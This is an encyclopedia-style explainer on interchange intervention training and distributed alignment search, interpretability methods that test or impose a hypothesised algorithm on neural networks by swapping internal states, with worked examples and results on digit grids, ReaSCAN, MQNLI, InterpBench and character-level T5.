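# Distributed alignment search and interchange intervention training

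## Testing a hypothesised algorithm by swapping internal states

Interchange intervention training (IIT) and distributed alignment search (DAS) are two methods from interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Both start with a simple, human-readable algorithm and concern whether a network computes its answers the same way. IIT adjusts the weights until the network works like the algorithm. DAS leaves the weights unchanged and searches the network's internal states for the parts that play the roles of the algorithm's variables. A group at Stanford University developed both methods. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced IIT, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS.

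Both methods build on an older experiment, in which a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it should under the hypothesised algorithm.

### Networks and algorithms as causal models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, from the previous layer's numbers. Each number in a hidden state is the value of one neuron. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate hidden state for each token at every layer. BERT, the language model in the earliest studies of this kind, has 12 layers and so 12 hidden states per token. A site is a combination of a layer and a token position where a researcher can read or overwrite a hidden state.

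A network and an algorithm can be compared by describing both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. For example, an algorithm for "p and q" can have a variable V1 that copies p, a variable V2 that copies q, and an output V3 that is true (T) when V1 and V2 are both true, and false (F) otherwise. In a network, each neuron is a variable, and its mechanism is the weighted sum that computes it. The algorithm is called the high-level model, H, and the network is called the low-level model, N.

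An intervention replaces the mechanism that computes a variable with a constant chosen by the experimenter. The variable then takes that value whatever the input, and everything downstream of it is computed using that value. In most sciences such experiments are difficult or impossible. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a neural network is a closed system that the experimenter controls completely, so unobservable causes are not a problem.

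M(x) is the run of a model M on the input x, meaning the values that all its variables take. M[X ← v](x) is the same run with the variable X held at v. X(s) is the value that X takes when the input is s.

### The interchange intervention

Holding a neuron at an arbitrary constant makes a poor test, because nobody knows beforehand which numbers in a hidden state stand for "true". The interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, gets round this by borrowing the value from another run. It needs two inputs: the base, whose run the experimenter edits, and the source, whose run supplies the replacement. In the notation above it is

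M[X ← X(s)](b)

or in words: run the model on the base b, but give X the value it has on the source s.

For example, a high-level model of "p and q" might receive the base input (F, T) and the source input (T, T). On the base, V1 is F, V2 is T and the output is F. On the source, V1 is T. The swap reruns the base with V1 held at its source value, T. V2 keeps its base value, T, so both arguments are true and the output becomes T. The high-level model's output under the swap is the counterfactual label.

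The same swap can give a different result in a network. Geiger and colleagues give a network with two hidden neurons that solves the same task. It encodes T as 1 and F as 0, and it computes H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. Its output is O = H1 + H2 − 1.8, and it answers T when O is above zero.

| Input (p, q) | H1 | H2 | O | Answer |
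|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | F |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | F |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | F |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | T |

The network answers all four inputs correctly. Suppose we hypothesise that H1 plays the role of V1 and H2 the role of V2. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the swap sets H1 to 0.60 and leaves H2 at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.80 = −0.26, so the network answers F where the algorithm gives T. The hypothesis is therefore false, and we could not have found this by checking the network's answers on ordinary inputs.

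Many algorithms compute the same function, so a network's outputs on ordinary inputs don't show which one it uses. Geiger and colleagues (2021) use a network that adds three digits, x + y + z. It might add x and y first, or y and z first, and the totals agree on all 1,000 inputs. Swapping internal states distinguishes these algorithms. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 9), replacing the base's value of x + y with the source's gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, while replacing the value of y + z gives 1 + 5 + 9 = 15.

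### Alignment, abstraction and the score

An alignment is the researcher's proposal for which neurons represent which high-level variable. It assigns each variable X a set of neurons, G, and a function τ that translates the values of those neurons into a value of X. For inputs and outputs, the translation follows from how people use the network: an input of 1 means T, and so does an output above zero. For the variables in between, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) derives the translation from runs of the network. If an input puts the neurons in G into a certain state, τ maps that state to the value H gives X on the same input. This fails if two inputs produce the same neuron state but H gives X different values, in which case the network does not implement the algorithm under this alignment. Neurons outside every group are left out of the comparison.

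With an alignment in hand, the claim that the network implements the algorithm gets an exact form. H is a constructive causal abstraction of N when, for every input x and every intervention I ← i on the network that the alignment can translate,

τ( N[I ← i](x) ) = H[ τ(I ← i) ]( τ(x) )

Suppose we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. The relation holds when we always get the same values by translating the input and the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

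For a single variable X and its neurons G, the practical test is whether N[G ← G(s)](b) and H[X ← X(s)](b) give the same label for every base b and source s. A network can pass this test and still be much more complicated than the algorithm. In the digit adder, the neurons that stand for x + y may receive connections from z, and their values may correlate with z. But if all the swaps match, any information those neurons carry about z does not affect the output.

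On small problems a researcher can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of one network by hand for this purpose. The input is two pairs of shapes, drawn from three possible shapes, and the correct output is "true" when the shapes are equal in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm decides whether the shapes in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. There are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source when one result is swapped, and 531,441 when both are swapped at once from separate sources. The network gives the counterfactual label every time, because its weights were chosen to ensure this.

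Networks that learn their weights from data rarely do so well, and their inputs are too many to pair off exhaustively. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that match:

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ over all pairs (b, s) of 1{ label of N[G ← G(s)](b) = label of H[X ← X(s)](b) }

Here n is the number of inputs, and the term in braces is 1 when the labels agree and 0 when they differ. In practice the sum runs over a random sample of pairs. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

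Geiger and colleagues, in the IIT paper, calculate IIA for another small network that computes "p and q" without error. Its hidden neurons are 0.45p + 0.05q and 0.05p + 0.5q, and it answers T when their sum exceeds 1. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping either of two variables gives 32 interventions. The network's output differs from the algorithm's in six of them, so IIA is 81.25%. In one of the six, the base is (F, T) and the source is (T, F). Swapping the first neuron brings the sum to 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers F where the algorithm gives T.

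In 24 of the 32 interventions, the counterfactual label is the same as the unedited base's label, so a neuron with no influence on the output would score 75%. The 81.25% IIA is only 6.25 points higher. An IIA figure means little unless we know what a useless alignment would score on the same pairs.

Swaps also leave many possible interventions untested. The replacement value always comes from a real input, so the neurons in G never take a value that no input produces. (The network as a whole can still enter a new state, since no input to the network just described gives the combination 0.45 and 0.5.) Swaps therefore don't show what would happen if someone set a neuron to 0.3 or 50. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) recasts the various definitions of abstraction in one mathematical framework. It treats abstraction under interchange interventions as a separate kind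 and calls these interventions "weaker" than ones that may set a variable to any of its values. A perfect IIA thus supports claims about swaps between inputs of the kind tested, but predictions about other edits to the network need their own evidence.

### What a probe cannot show

Before swaps came into use, the common way to look for a variable inside a network was to train a probe, a small and often linear classifier that predicts the variable from hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states carry information about the variable, but the network may not use it. For example, if a network had an extra neuron that copied p but had no outgoing connections, a probe would read p from it perfectly, yet swapping its value would never change an answer. Geiger and colleagues (2021) construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no causal role.

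The difference also appears in trained models. The same paper uses both probes and swaps to look for the relation between the object phrases of two sentences, in a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Probes found the relation at nearly every site tested, even after subtracting the accuracy of a control probe trained on random labels. Swaps had the right effect at only a few sites. Probes remain useful as a quick first look, but on this evidence they flag far too many sites.

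### Searching by hand

The first studies to use interchange interventions were on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis true. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) wrote 2,678 examples in which the premise and hypothesis differ by one word. Flowers are plants, so "holding flowers" entails "holding plants", and adding "not" to both reverses the entailment. The high-level model computes the relation between the two words as its only intermediate variable, then returns that relation, or its reverse if the sentence contains "not".

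After training on an ordinary inference dataset, BERT got 2.2% of the negated examples right. Further training on some of them raised its accuracy to 90.0% on word pairs it had not seen under negation. The researchers then looked for the variable in this retrained model at 36 sites, covering three tokens (the two differing words and a marker at the start of the input) at each of 12 layers. Probes could recover the word relation at 34 of these sites. After trial swaps at all 36, the researchers chose layer 3 above the hypothesis word and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

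"Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation" looks for groups of examples within which every swap matches, since a match on the whole dataset was not expected. A greedy search found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸. Many swaps inside each group changed the answer, so the matches don't come only from swaps that had no effect. Still, the largest group holds under 4% of the examples and draws on 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so even "partially" may overstate the match.

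Geiger and colleagues (2021) used a harder dataset, whose sentences combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. A tree-structured algorithm labels the data by working out relations between short phrases and combining them into relations between longer ones. BERT reached 88.5% on the test set, and an older recurrent network reached 46.3%. For each node of the tree, the researchers wrote a reduced high-level model with that node as its only intermediate variable. As possible locations for the variable, they tested the hidden states above some or all of the tokens in the node's phrase and, for BERT, those above two special markers. At each location they ran a million swaps, using 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly.

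Instead of using IIA as the score, the researchers drew a graph with the examples as points. They joined two examples when the network's output matched the algorithm's after a swap in each direction, then took the largest set in which every example was joined to every other. The algorithm abstracts the network perfectly on such a set. They also required that at least one swap within the set change the algorithm's answer. BERT had sizeable sets for almost every node in the algorithm, while the recurrent network's were much smaller. In BERT, for example, the relation between the object phrases aligned best with layer 4 above the adjective in the premise's object.

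The DAS paper identifies two problems that these results left. One is the number of candidate alignments. The 2020 and 2021 studies swapped whole hidden states at hand-picked tokens because testing every possibility was infeasible. A hidden state in the base version of BERT has 768 neurons, and any subset of them could represent a variable, which gives 2⁷⁶⁸ candidates at a single site. A brute-force search can cover only a tiny fraction of these. When it finds nothing, the network may lack the variable, or the search may have missed it.

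The other problem is the assumption that each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues call such alignments localist and see no reason to expect networks to be organised this way. Cognitive scientists including Smolensky, Rumelhart and McClelland argued in 1986 that a concept can be a pattern across many neurons and that one neuron can take part in several concepts. In the network in the table above, each hidden neuron mixes p and q, which is why swapping H1 failed. The network does fully represent p and q, but along two directions tilted 20 degrees away from the neurons. Swaps along those directions match every time, so the earlier failure was due to the alignment. IIT avoids the search by fixing an alignment in advance and training the network to satisfy it, whereas DAS keeps the network frozen and uses gradient descent to find the tilted directions.

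## Interchange intervention training: fitting the network to the algorithm

In the studies described so far, researchers used swaps to examine trained networks. IIT makes the same swaps during training, while the network is also learning its ordinary task from data.

### One training step

This example uses the digit adder again, with inputs from Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*. The researcher wants a group of hidden neurons, G, to hold the subtotal of the first two numbers. One training step goes as follows.

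1. Draw a base and a source from the training data, say (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6).
2. Run the algorithm on the source and record the subtotal, 9. Run it on the base with the subtotal held at 9. The result, 9 + 5 = 14, is the counterfactual label.
3. Run the network on the source and store the values of the neurons in G.
4. Run the network on the base, overwriting G with the stored values.
5. Compute the loss, a number that grows with the distance between the network's output and 14.
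6. Use backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the layers, to find each weight's contribution to the loss, and change the weights to reduce it.

No dataset supplies the label in step 2. The algorithm produces it, so every pair of ordinary examples yields a new training case.

Backpropagation starts at the output. Above the swap there is only one computation, and each weight receives one contribution. At the swap the path splits. The values in G came from the source run, so their share of the error travels down through that run, while the error of the remaining neurons travels down through the base run. Both runs use the same weights, so a weight θ below the swap receives two contributions. With L for the loss, g for the swapped neurons and r for everything the network kept from the base run at that layer, the gradient is

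∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂g) · (∂g(s)/∂θ) + (∂L/∂r) · (∂r(b)/∂θ)

The source term trains the lower layers to write the variable's value into G, and the base term trains them to put whatever else the answer requires into the other neurons. If the software treated the stored values as constants, the source term would be zero, and the lower layers would get no signal about what to write into G.

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a software library for editing hidden states, implements IIT with its ordinary swap code plus one instruction that turns on gradients for the network's weights. DAS uses the same loss but freezes the weights and trains a rotation.

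### The loss and its guarantee

For a high-level model H with one intermediate variable V, and a network N with weights θ, the IIT loss is

L(θ) = Σ over all pairs (b, s) of Loss( H[V ← V(s)](b), N[G ← G(s)](b) )

The function Loss compares the algorithm's label with the network's logits, its raw output scores. Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the algorithm's label. Other choices work too. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers that take several kinds of input, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

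If H has several intermediate variables, each gets its own loss, computed with a version of H that keeps only that variable between input and output. When the base and source inputs are the same, the pair contributes the ordinary training loss. Random draws seldom produce such pairs, so researchers add the ordinary loss as a separate term.

When the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of base and source inputs, the algorithm H is a causal abstraction of the network N. The proof needs a loss function that is never negative and equals zero only when the network's answer matches the algorithm's. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so the network's answer after the swap equals the algorithm's for every base and source. This is the definition of abstraction for a single variable. The argument covers only one variable at a time, so a network could have zero loss for each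 variable separately and still disagree with the algorithm when two variables are swapped at once from different sources.

The converse fails, because a network can give the right answer after every swap while its loss stays above zero. The answer depends only on which score is highest, whereas cross-entropy also penalises low confidence. Cross-entropy never reaches zero while the scores are finite, so the guarantee describes a limit that training approaches. In practice, a trained network is judged by its IIA on pairs it was not trained on.

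### One update to the conjunction network

The "p and q" network that scored an IIA of 81.25% in the previous section illustrates both points. Its output is O = H1 + H2 − 1, where H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q and H2 = 0.05p + 0.5q. For the inputs (T, T), (T, F), (F, T) and (F, F), O is 0.05, −0.5, −0.45 and −1. Only the first is above zero, the threshold for T, so ordinary training has nothing to correct. However, (T, T) exceeds the threshold by only 0.05, and only because each hidden neuron gets a small contribution from the "wrong" input. Swaps can remove that contribution, as in the failing swap with base (F, T) and source (T, F), where O is −0.05.

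Geiger and colleagues apply one IIT update to a swap that produces this state. The weights they publish after the update match one gradient step on cross-entropy with a learning rate (which scales each adjustment) of 0.1. At O = −0.05 the network gives T a probability of 0.4875, which is 0.5125 below 1, so the bias rises by 0.1 × 0.5125, or about 0.051, to −0.9488. The weight from p to H1 rises by the same amount, to 0.5012, because p is true in the run that supplied H1. The weight from q to H2 rises to 0.5512 because q is true in the run that supplied H2. The other two input weights stay at 0.05 because their inputs were false. The output weights become 1.0231 and 1.0256. The network is too small for the double gradient to appear, because no weight feeds both H1 and H2.

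Eight of the 32 possible swaps should give T. These eight produce four different combinations of hidden values, two swaps for each combination.

| H1 from the run on | H2 from the run on | O before the update | O after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | (T, T) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (T, T) | (F, T) | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| (T, F) | (T, T) | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| (T, F) | (F, T) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

Before the update, the last three rows fail, which accounts for all six errors. Afterwards, every row gives T, the swaps that should give F still do, and IIA is 100%. H is now a causal abstraction of the network, even though the cross-entropy on the swap used for training has fallen only from 0.72 to 0.63.

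### Other ways to train with the algorithm

An algorithm can guide training without any swapping of hidden states, so a fair test of IIT has to compare it with simpler methods that use the same knowledge. Geiger and colleagues compare it with two such methods in their 2022 case studies.

Multi-task training attaches a small linear classifier to the neurons in G and trains it to predict the variable's value. The classifier is in effect a probe, except that its gradient also updates the network's weights. This trains G to encode the variable's value, but it doesn't require later layers to use that value. IIT does require later layers to use what G encodes, and its training labels are the final answers that follow from the variable's value, not the value itself.

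Data augmentation swaps pieces of the inputs, for instance by pasting part of one image into another, and uses the algorithm to label the result. It does not use the network's hidden states.

The case studies used an image classifier, a recurrent network and BERT-base. All three are much smaller than later language models, so the results are best treated as evidence of what IIT could do in 2022.

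### Pointing at digits

The image task comes from *Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021). Each input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten MNIST digits. The top-left digit is a pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9.

To test whether a network learns this rule, Zhang and colleagues removed certain digits from certain positions in the training data. The digits 1 to 3 never appear at the top right, 4 to 6 never at the bottom left, and 7, 8, 9 and 0 never at the bottom right. The test set consists of these missing cases. Two standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data but did worse than random guessing on the test. In training, a pointer of 0 never goes with the answers 1, 2 or 3, so the networks learned to give those answers very low scores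 whenever the pointer was 0. In the test, the right answer for a pointer of 0 is always one of those three.

Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on this task. Their algorithm has one variable for each of the four digits and a rule that follows the pointer. They aligned each digit's variable with a quadrant of the early layer after the first max-pooling step, which shrinks the image by keeping the largest value in each small patch. In initial trials, each quadrant had to lie directly above its own digit, and alignments nearer the output were ineffective.

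The four variables have the same possible values, 0 to 9, so training also used typed swaps, which put the value of one variable in the source into a different variable in the base. For example, the source's bottom-left digit can replace the base's top-right digit. The loss covers all 16 combinations of source and base positions.

| Training method | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, test data | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
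|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT without typed swaps | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |

Typed swaps account for almost the whole gain. A swap between matching positions can never put a 2 at the top right, because no training image has one there. A typed swap can copy a 2 from the bottom left to the top right, and the algorithm gives the correct label for the result. IIT with typed swaps therefore trains the network on internal versions of cases missing from the training data. Data augmentation, which moves quadrants between positions in the images themselves, achieves nearly the same gain.

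IIT and data augmentation may be even more similar than they appear. ResNet18 has only one convolution before its first max-pooling step, and a convolution applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so swapping quadrants at that point is similar to pasting one picture over another. IIT leads data augmentation by three points, but the published table gives only one figure per method, with no spread across training runs, so the lead could be partly chance.

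The early alignment also helps explain why the standard network has an IIA of 88.80% on training data. Its quadrants hold something close to the digit images, so swapping quadrants works much like swapping the digits. Geiger and colleagues attribute this IIA to convolutions preserving the spatial position of information.

IIT without typed swaps has the highest IIA of all on the training data, where its score is near-perfect, and the lowest on the test data. Multi-task training alone also fails completely, for a similar reason. Its classifier for the top-right position is never trained on a 1, 2 or 3 there either.

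### Following commands in a grid

*ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test in which an agent on a six-by-six grid receives a command such as "walk to the red square cautiously" and must produce a sequence of actions. The grid contains extra objects, placed so that a network that gets the size, colour or shape wrong will usually head for the wrong object. An answer counts only if the whole sequence is correct. The baseline network scored 93.64% on simple commands of the kind it had trained on.

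The IIT study used the same network. One part encodes the command, another encodes the grid, and a recurrent decoder writes out the actions. The algorithm reads the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the target, computes its row and column distance, and produces the actions. Geiger and colleagues split the command encoder's 75-number output at the noun into three blocks of 25, one each for size, colour and shape. They split the decoder's 100-number starting state in half, with one half for the row distance and the other for the column distance.

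Four test sets contain combinations missing from the training data:

- Novel colour: commands that mention a yellow square, after training on yellow circles and red squares.
- Novel size: commands that mention a small cylinder, after training on big cylinders and small squares.
- Novel direction: targets to the south-west of the agent, which always starts facing east and needs three left turns to reach them.
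- Novel length: targets that take 11 to 13 actions, after training on sequences of at most 10.

The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of action sequences that were entirely right. The second is the same percentage after swaps. Both are averages over three training runs.

| Training method | Novel colour | Novel size | Novel direction | Novel length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 / 44.26 | 41.67 / 35.57 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 5.72 / 0.30 |
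| Multi-task | 76.91 / 68.42 | 39.46 / 45.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9.05 / 0.19 |
| IIT | 74.12 / 70.63 | 65.65 / 65.18 | 0.26 / 5.24 | 10.20 / 4.75 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 / 70.73 | 74.84 / 75.34 | 14.72 / 11.79 | 25.82 / 8.49 |

IIT alone is clearly more accurate only on novel size. On novel colour it is slightly less accurate than multi-task training, though the gap is smaller than the standard deviations of five to six points. On novel length the two are indistinguishable, with standard deviations of more than five points each. On novel direction IIT is correct on about one in 400 examples.

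That failure is surprising, because swaps could in principle supply the missing cases, as they did for the digits. If the base's target lies to the south-east and the source's to the north-west, taking the column distance from the source gives a target to the south-west. Putting the right combination into the starting state evidently wasn't enough to make the decoder write an unfamiliar sequence.

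Combining IIT with multi-task training gives the best accuracy in every column, but it still gets 85% of the novel directions and 74% of the novel lengths wrong. Geiger and colleagues conclude that IIT is essential for generalising on this task. The results support that conclusion for the combined method on the two harder tests, where every other method fails or nearly fails. Geiger and colleagues report no data augmentation result for this task, although it was the strongest competing method on the digits.

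### Teaching BERT a relation between phrases

The language study again used MQNLI (Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference), the dataset behind the tree-structured algorithm in the previous section. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues found that BERT only partly followed that algorithm. In 2022, they hypothesized that BERT would solve the task if training made it fully represent the algorithm's variable.

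The experiment used the hardest version of the dataset, whose training set is just large enough for a simple symbolic model to get every test example right. The reduced algorithm has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, including any adverb and the object. For example, one pair is "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". Happily eating stale bread entails eating bread, and the algorithm uses this relation to work out that the sentences contradict each other.

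Geiger and colleagues aligned the variable with the hidden state above the first sentence's verb, and repeated the experiment at layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They drew 50,000 bases and gave each one 20 sources, for a total of a million pairs. They tried to ensure that the swap would change the algorithm's answer for 10 of the 20 sources. A network whose output doesn't depend on the swapped state would then get about half the pairs wrong.

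IIT brought both test accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the variable was at layer 6 or later, but accuracy was lower when it was in the first few layers. A plausible reason is that the state above the verb has had few layers by then in which to collect information from the other words of the phrase. An alignment that the network can't easily satisfy can therefore lower its ordinary accuracy too.

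Data augmentation, which replaced one sentence pair's verb phrases with another's, also gave almost perfect accuracy at every layer tested, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low. Geiger and colleagues take this to mean that IIT is needed to make a network both accurate and interpretable.

That conclusion goes too far, because only the IIT networks were trained to keep the variable above the verb, so a comparison at that site favours them. The augmented BERT may compute the same relation and store it above another word, or spread it over several. A low IIA at one site can't rule this out, just as a hand search that finds nothing can't. The experiment does show that perfect accuracy on a demanding test doesn't guarantee a chosen internal structure, and that IIT can impose one without losing accuracy.

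### What the researcher has to supply

IIT starts from an algorithm and an alignment that the researcher provides. The loss does not measure whether the algorithm describes the task well. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not the only one that solves ReaSCAN and may not be the best for generalisation.

The alignment matters at least as much. In principle a variable can be aligned with any hidden state, but on ReaSCAN the choice substantially affected accuracy and generalisation. Only an early layer worked on the digits, and only the later layers worked on MQNLI. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) also warns that different mappings can give different results. The pairing of bases with sources changed performance on ReaSCAN too, and Geiger and colleagues left that question for later work. When IIT fails,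 the cause may be the algorithm, the alignment, the pairs or the network, and the loss alone doesn't identify which.

The loss also doesn't directly constrain neurons outside the alignment, so they may still affect the answer in ways the algorithm doesn't describe. A later variant, Strict IIT, adds a constraint on these neurons. Because IIT changes the network's weights, a high IIA after training is no evidence about how the network worked before.

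Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, contrasts IIT with a method that needs no algorithm from the researcher. His system disables or replaces its own components, records what happens, and trains a model to predict the effects of interventions it hasn't tried. On a synthetic network with a known structure, raising the number of paired interventions from 4 to 56 cut the prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The system reliably found components that could stand in for each other, but not those that work only in combination. It learns to predict the effects of damage and repair, but anyone who wants to know which algorithm the network follows still has to propose one.

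## Stricter and applied versions of interchange intervention training

Neurons outside the alignment can still affect a network's answers after IIT. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-component network that computes 3x + 2, where only one component belongs to the alignment.

Suppose the three components compute A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, and the output is their sum. The algorithm has a single variable, 3x + 2, which is aligned with A. On the base input 1, the output is 5. If A takes its value from the source input 4, the output becomes 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. Every such swap matches, so the IIT loss is zero. But if B alone takes its value from the source, the output changes from 5 to 8, and nothing in the algorithm corresponds to that change.

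### Strict IIT

Strict IIT closes the gap by also swapping components that belong to no high-level variable. These swaps should leave the answer alone. With U for such a component and y(b) for the correct answer to the base, the added term is

L_strict(θ) = Σ over all pairs (b, s) of Loss( y(b), N[U ← U(s)](b) )

In the example, swapping B gives 8 where the correct answer is 5, so the loss is positive and training reduces B's influence.

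Strict IIT only makes sense if the algorithm accounts for the whole computation. If the digit adder's only variable is x + y, the third digit, z, has to reach the output through neurons outside the alignment, and Strict IIT would penalise their effect on the output. The researcher therefore has to give z its own variable and neurons.

For each pair of base and source, training goes through three updates.

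1. Pick a high-level variable at random and make an ordinary IIT update.
2. Pick an unaligned component at random, swap it, and reduce the difference between the output and the correct answer for the base.
3. Run the network on the base with no swap and reduce its ordinary error.

Training stops when, on validation data, IIA reaches 100% and all swaps on unaligned components leave the output unchanged.

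Swapping only one unaligned component at a time might let another become active and restore the right answer. A later version therefore swaps a random subset of the unaligned components at once, including each with 50% probability. It also adds the three losses together for a single update, which made training more stable.

### Networks with known circuits

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks for testing other interpretability methods. Many of these methods are used to find a circuit, the subset of a network's components that carries out a task. Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary trained network, so researchers can't check whether a method has found it. An earlier tool, Tracr, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as BERT. The circuits of the resulting networks are known by construction, but most of their weights are zero, so they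 don't closely resemble trained networks.

InterpBench consists of 86 transformers trained with Strict IIT. For 85 of them, the high-level model is a Tracr network. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the underlying programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, an existing collection. Typical programs reverse a sequence or flag spam keywords. For the remaining transformer, the high-level model is a simplified, hand-written circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. The aligned components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

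Gupta and colleagues validated 17 of the networks by swapping one component at a time and counting how often the answer changed. In 15 of the 17, no component outside the circuit changed more than 1% of the answers, and the largest effect in any network was 9%. When they trained networks on the same tasks with plain IIT, several components outside the circuit had large effects.

Other kinds of edit gave less tidy results. Zeroing a single component outside the circuit should have little effect, but in one network this changed at least 75% of the answers for half of those components. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable. When they replaced all the outside components at once with their average values, the 14 networks that choose among categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The two that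 output a number, whose answers counted as right only if they were within 0.05, fell to 0% and 52.5%.

The strictness loss permits an unaligned component to add a constant to the output, because a swap replaces the constant with itself. So "known circuit" here means known with respect to swaps between ordinary inputs.

Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks and scored how well each ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes connections whose removal has little effect. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask over components, and a variant learns a mask over connections. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, and a variant smooths those gradients. The second column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher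 than a randomly chosen score of the other method, so 50% means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.028 |
| Edge attribution patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Edge attribution patching, smoothed | 56% | 0.099 |

An earlier evaluation on a few tasks had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is better than both forms of subnetwork probing, but 54% is a negligible advantage over the connection-level form, whatever its p-value. The way the networks were made may also have affected the ranking. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until every score was perfect. This could handicap methods that rely on gradients, though it didn't hurt the smoothed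 version.

### Teaching a language model its letters

Most language models receive text as tokens, each a word or word piece, with nothing to indicate which letters a token contains, so they do badly at reversing strings or correcting spelling. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used IIT to make a model store the letters of each token.

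The algorithm has one variable per character. The network is T5-small, whose hidden states have 512 numbers. In the first encoder layer, each character gets a block of 16 numbers, with room for 16 characters per token. The other 256 numbers are left for other information.

The swap replaces one character's block with another's, and the two characters may be in different positions, as in the typed swaps on handwritten digits. For example, if the task is to reverse a string, with "abc" as the base and "def" as the source, copying the source's first block into the base's third position turns the string into "abd", so the counterfactual label is "dba". A simple program can supply the labels for reversal and for unit conversion, which only moves a decimal point. Unscrambling and spelling depend on English vocabulary, so for these harder tasks the researchers looked for a training example whose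 input was already the edited string and used that example's label.

Huang and colleagues also used the blocks to handle tokens that never occurred in training. They averaged the blocks for each letter over 2,000 training examples. When a new token appeared, they replaced it with familiar tokens and overwrote the blocks of those tokens with the averages for the new token's letters.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct. ByT5 is a larger model that reads text character by character. The spelling test contains errors that can be resolved only from the surrounding words, and the word search requires finding a hidden, reversed word that matches a paraphrased definition.

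| Model | Reversal, new tokens | Unscrambling, new tokens | Spelling in context | Word search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 0.25 | 2.91 | 36.59 | 64.13 |
| T5-small with IIT | 28.01 | 72.63 | 46.55 | 64.82 |
| ByT5 | 99.09 | 74.71 | 33.66 | 57.52 |

IIT improved T5-small on every test in the study, though by less than a point on this word search. The two large gains on new tokens depend on inserting the averaged letters, which is possible only because IIT fixed where each letter is stored. A model that reads characters is still far better at plain reversal. The IIT model's advantage over ByT5 on spelling in context is an advantage among small models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 50 worked examples in its prompt, reached 78.4% on that task.

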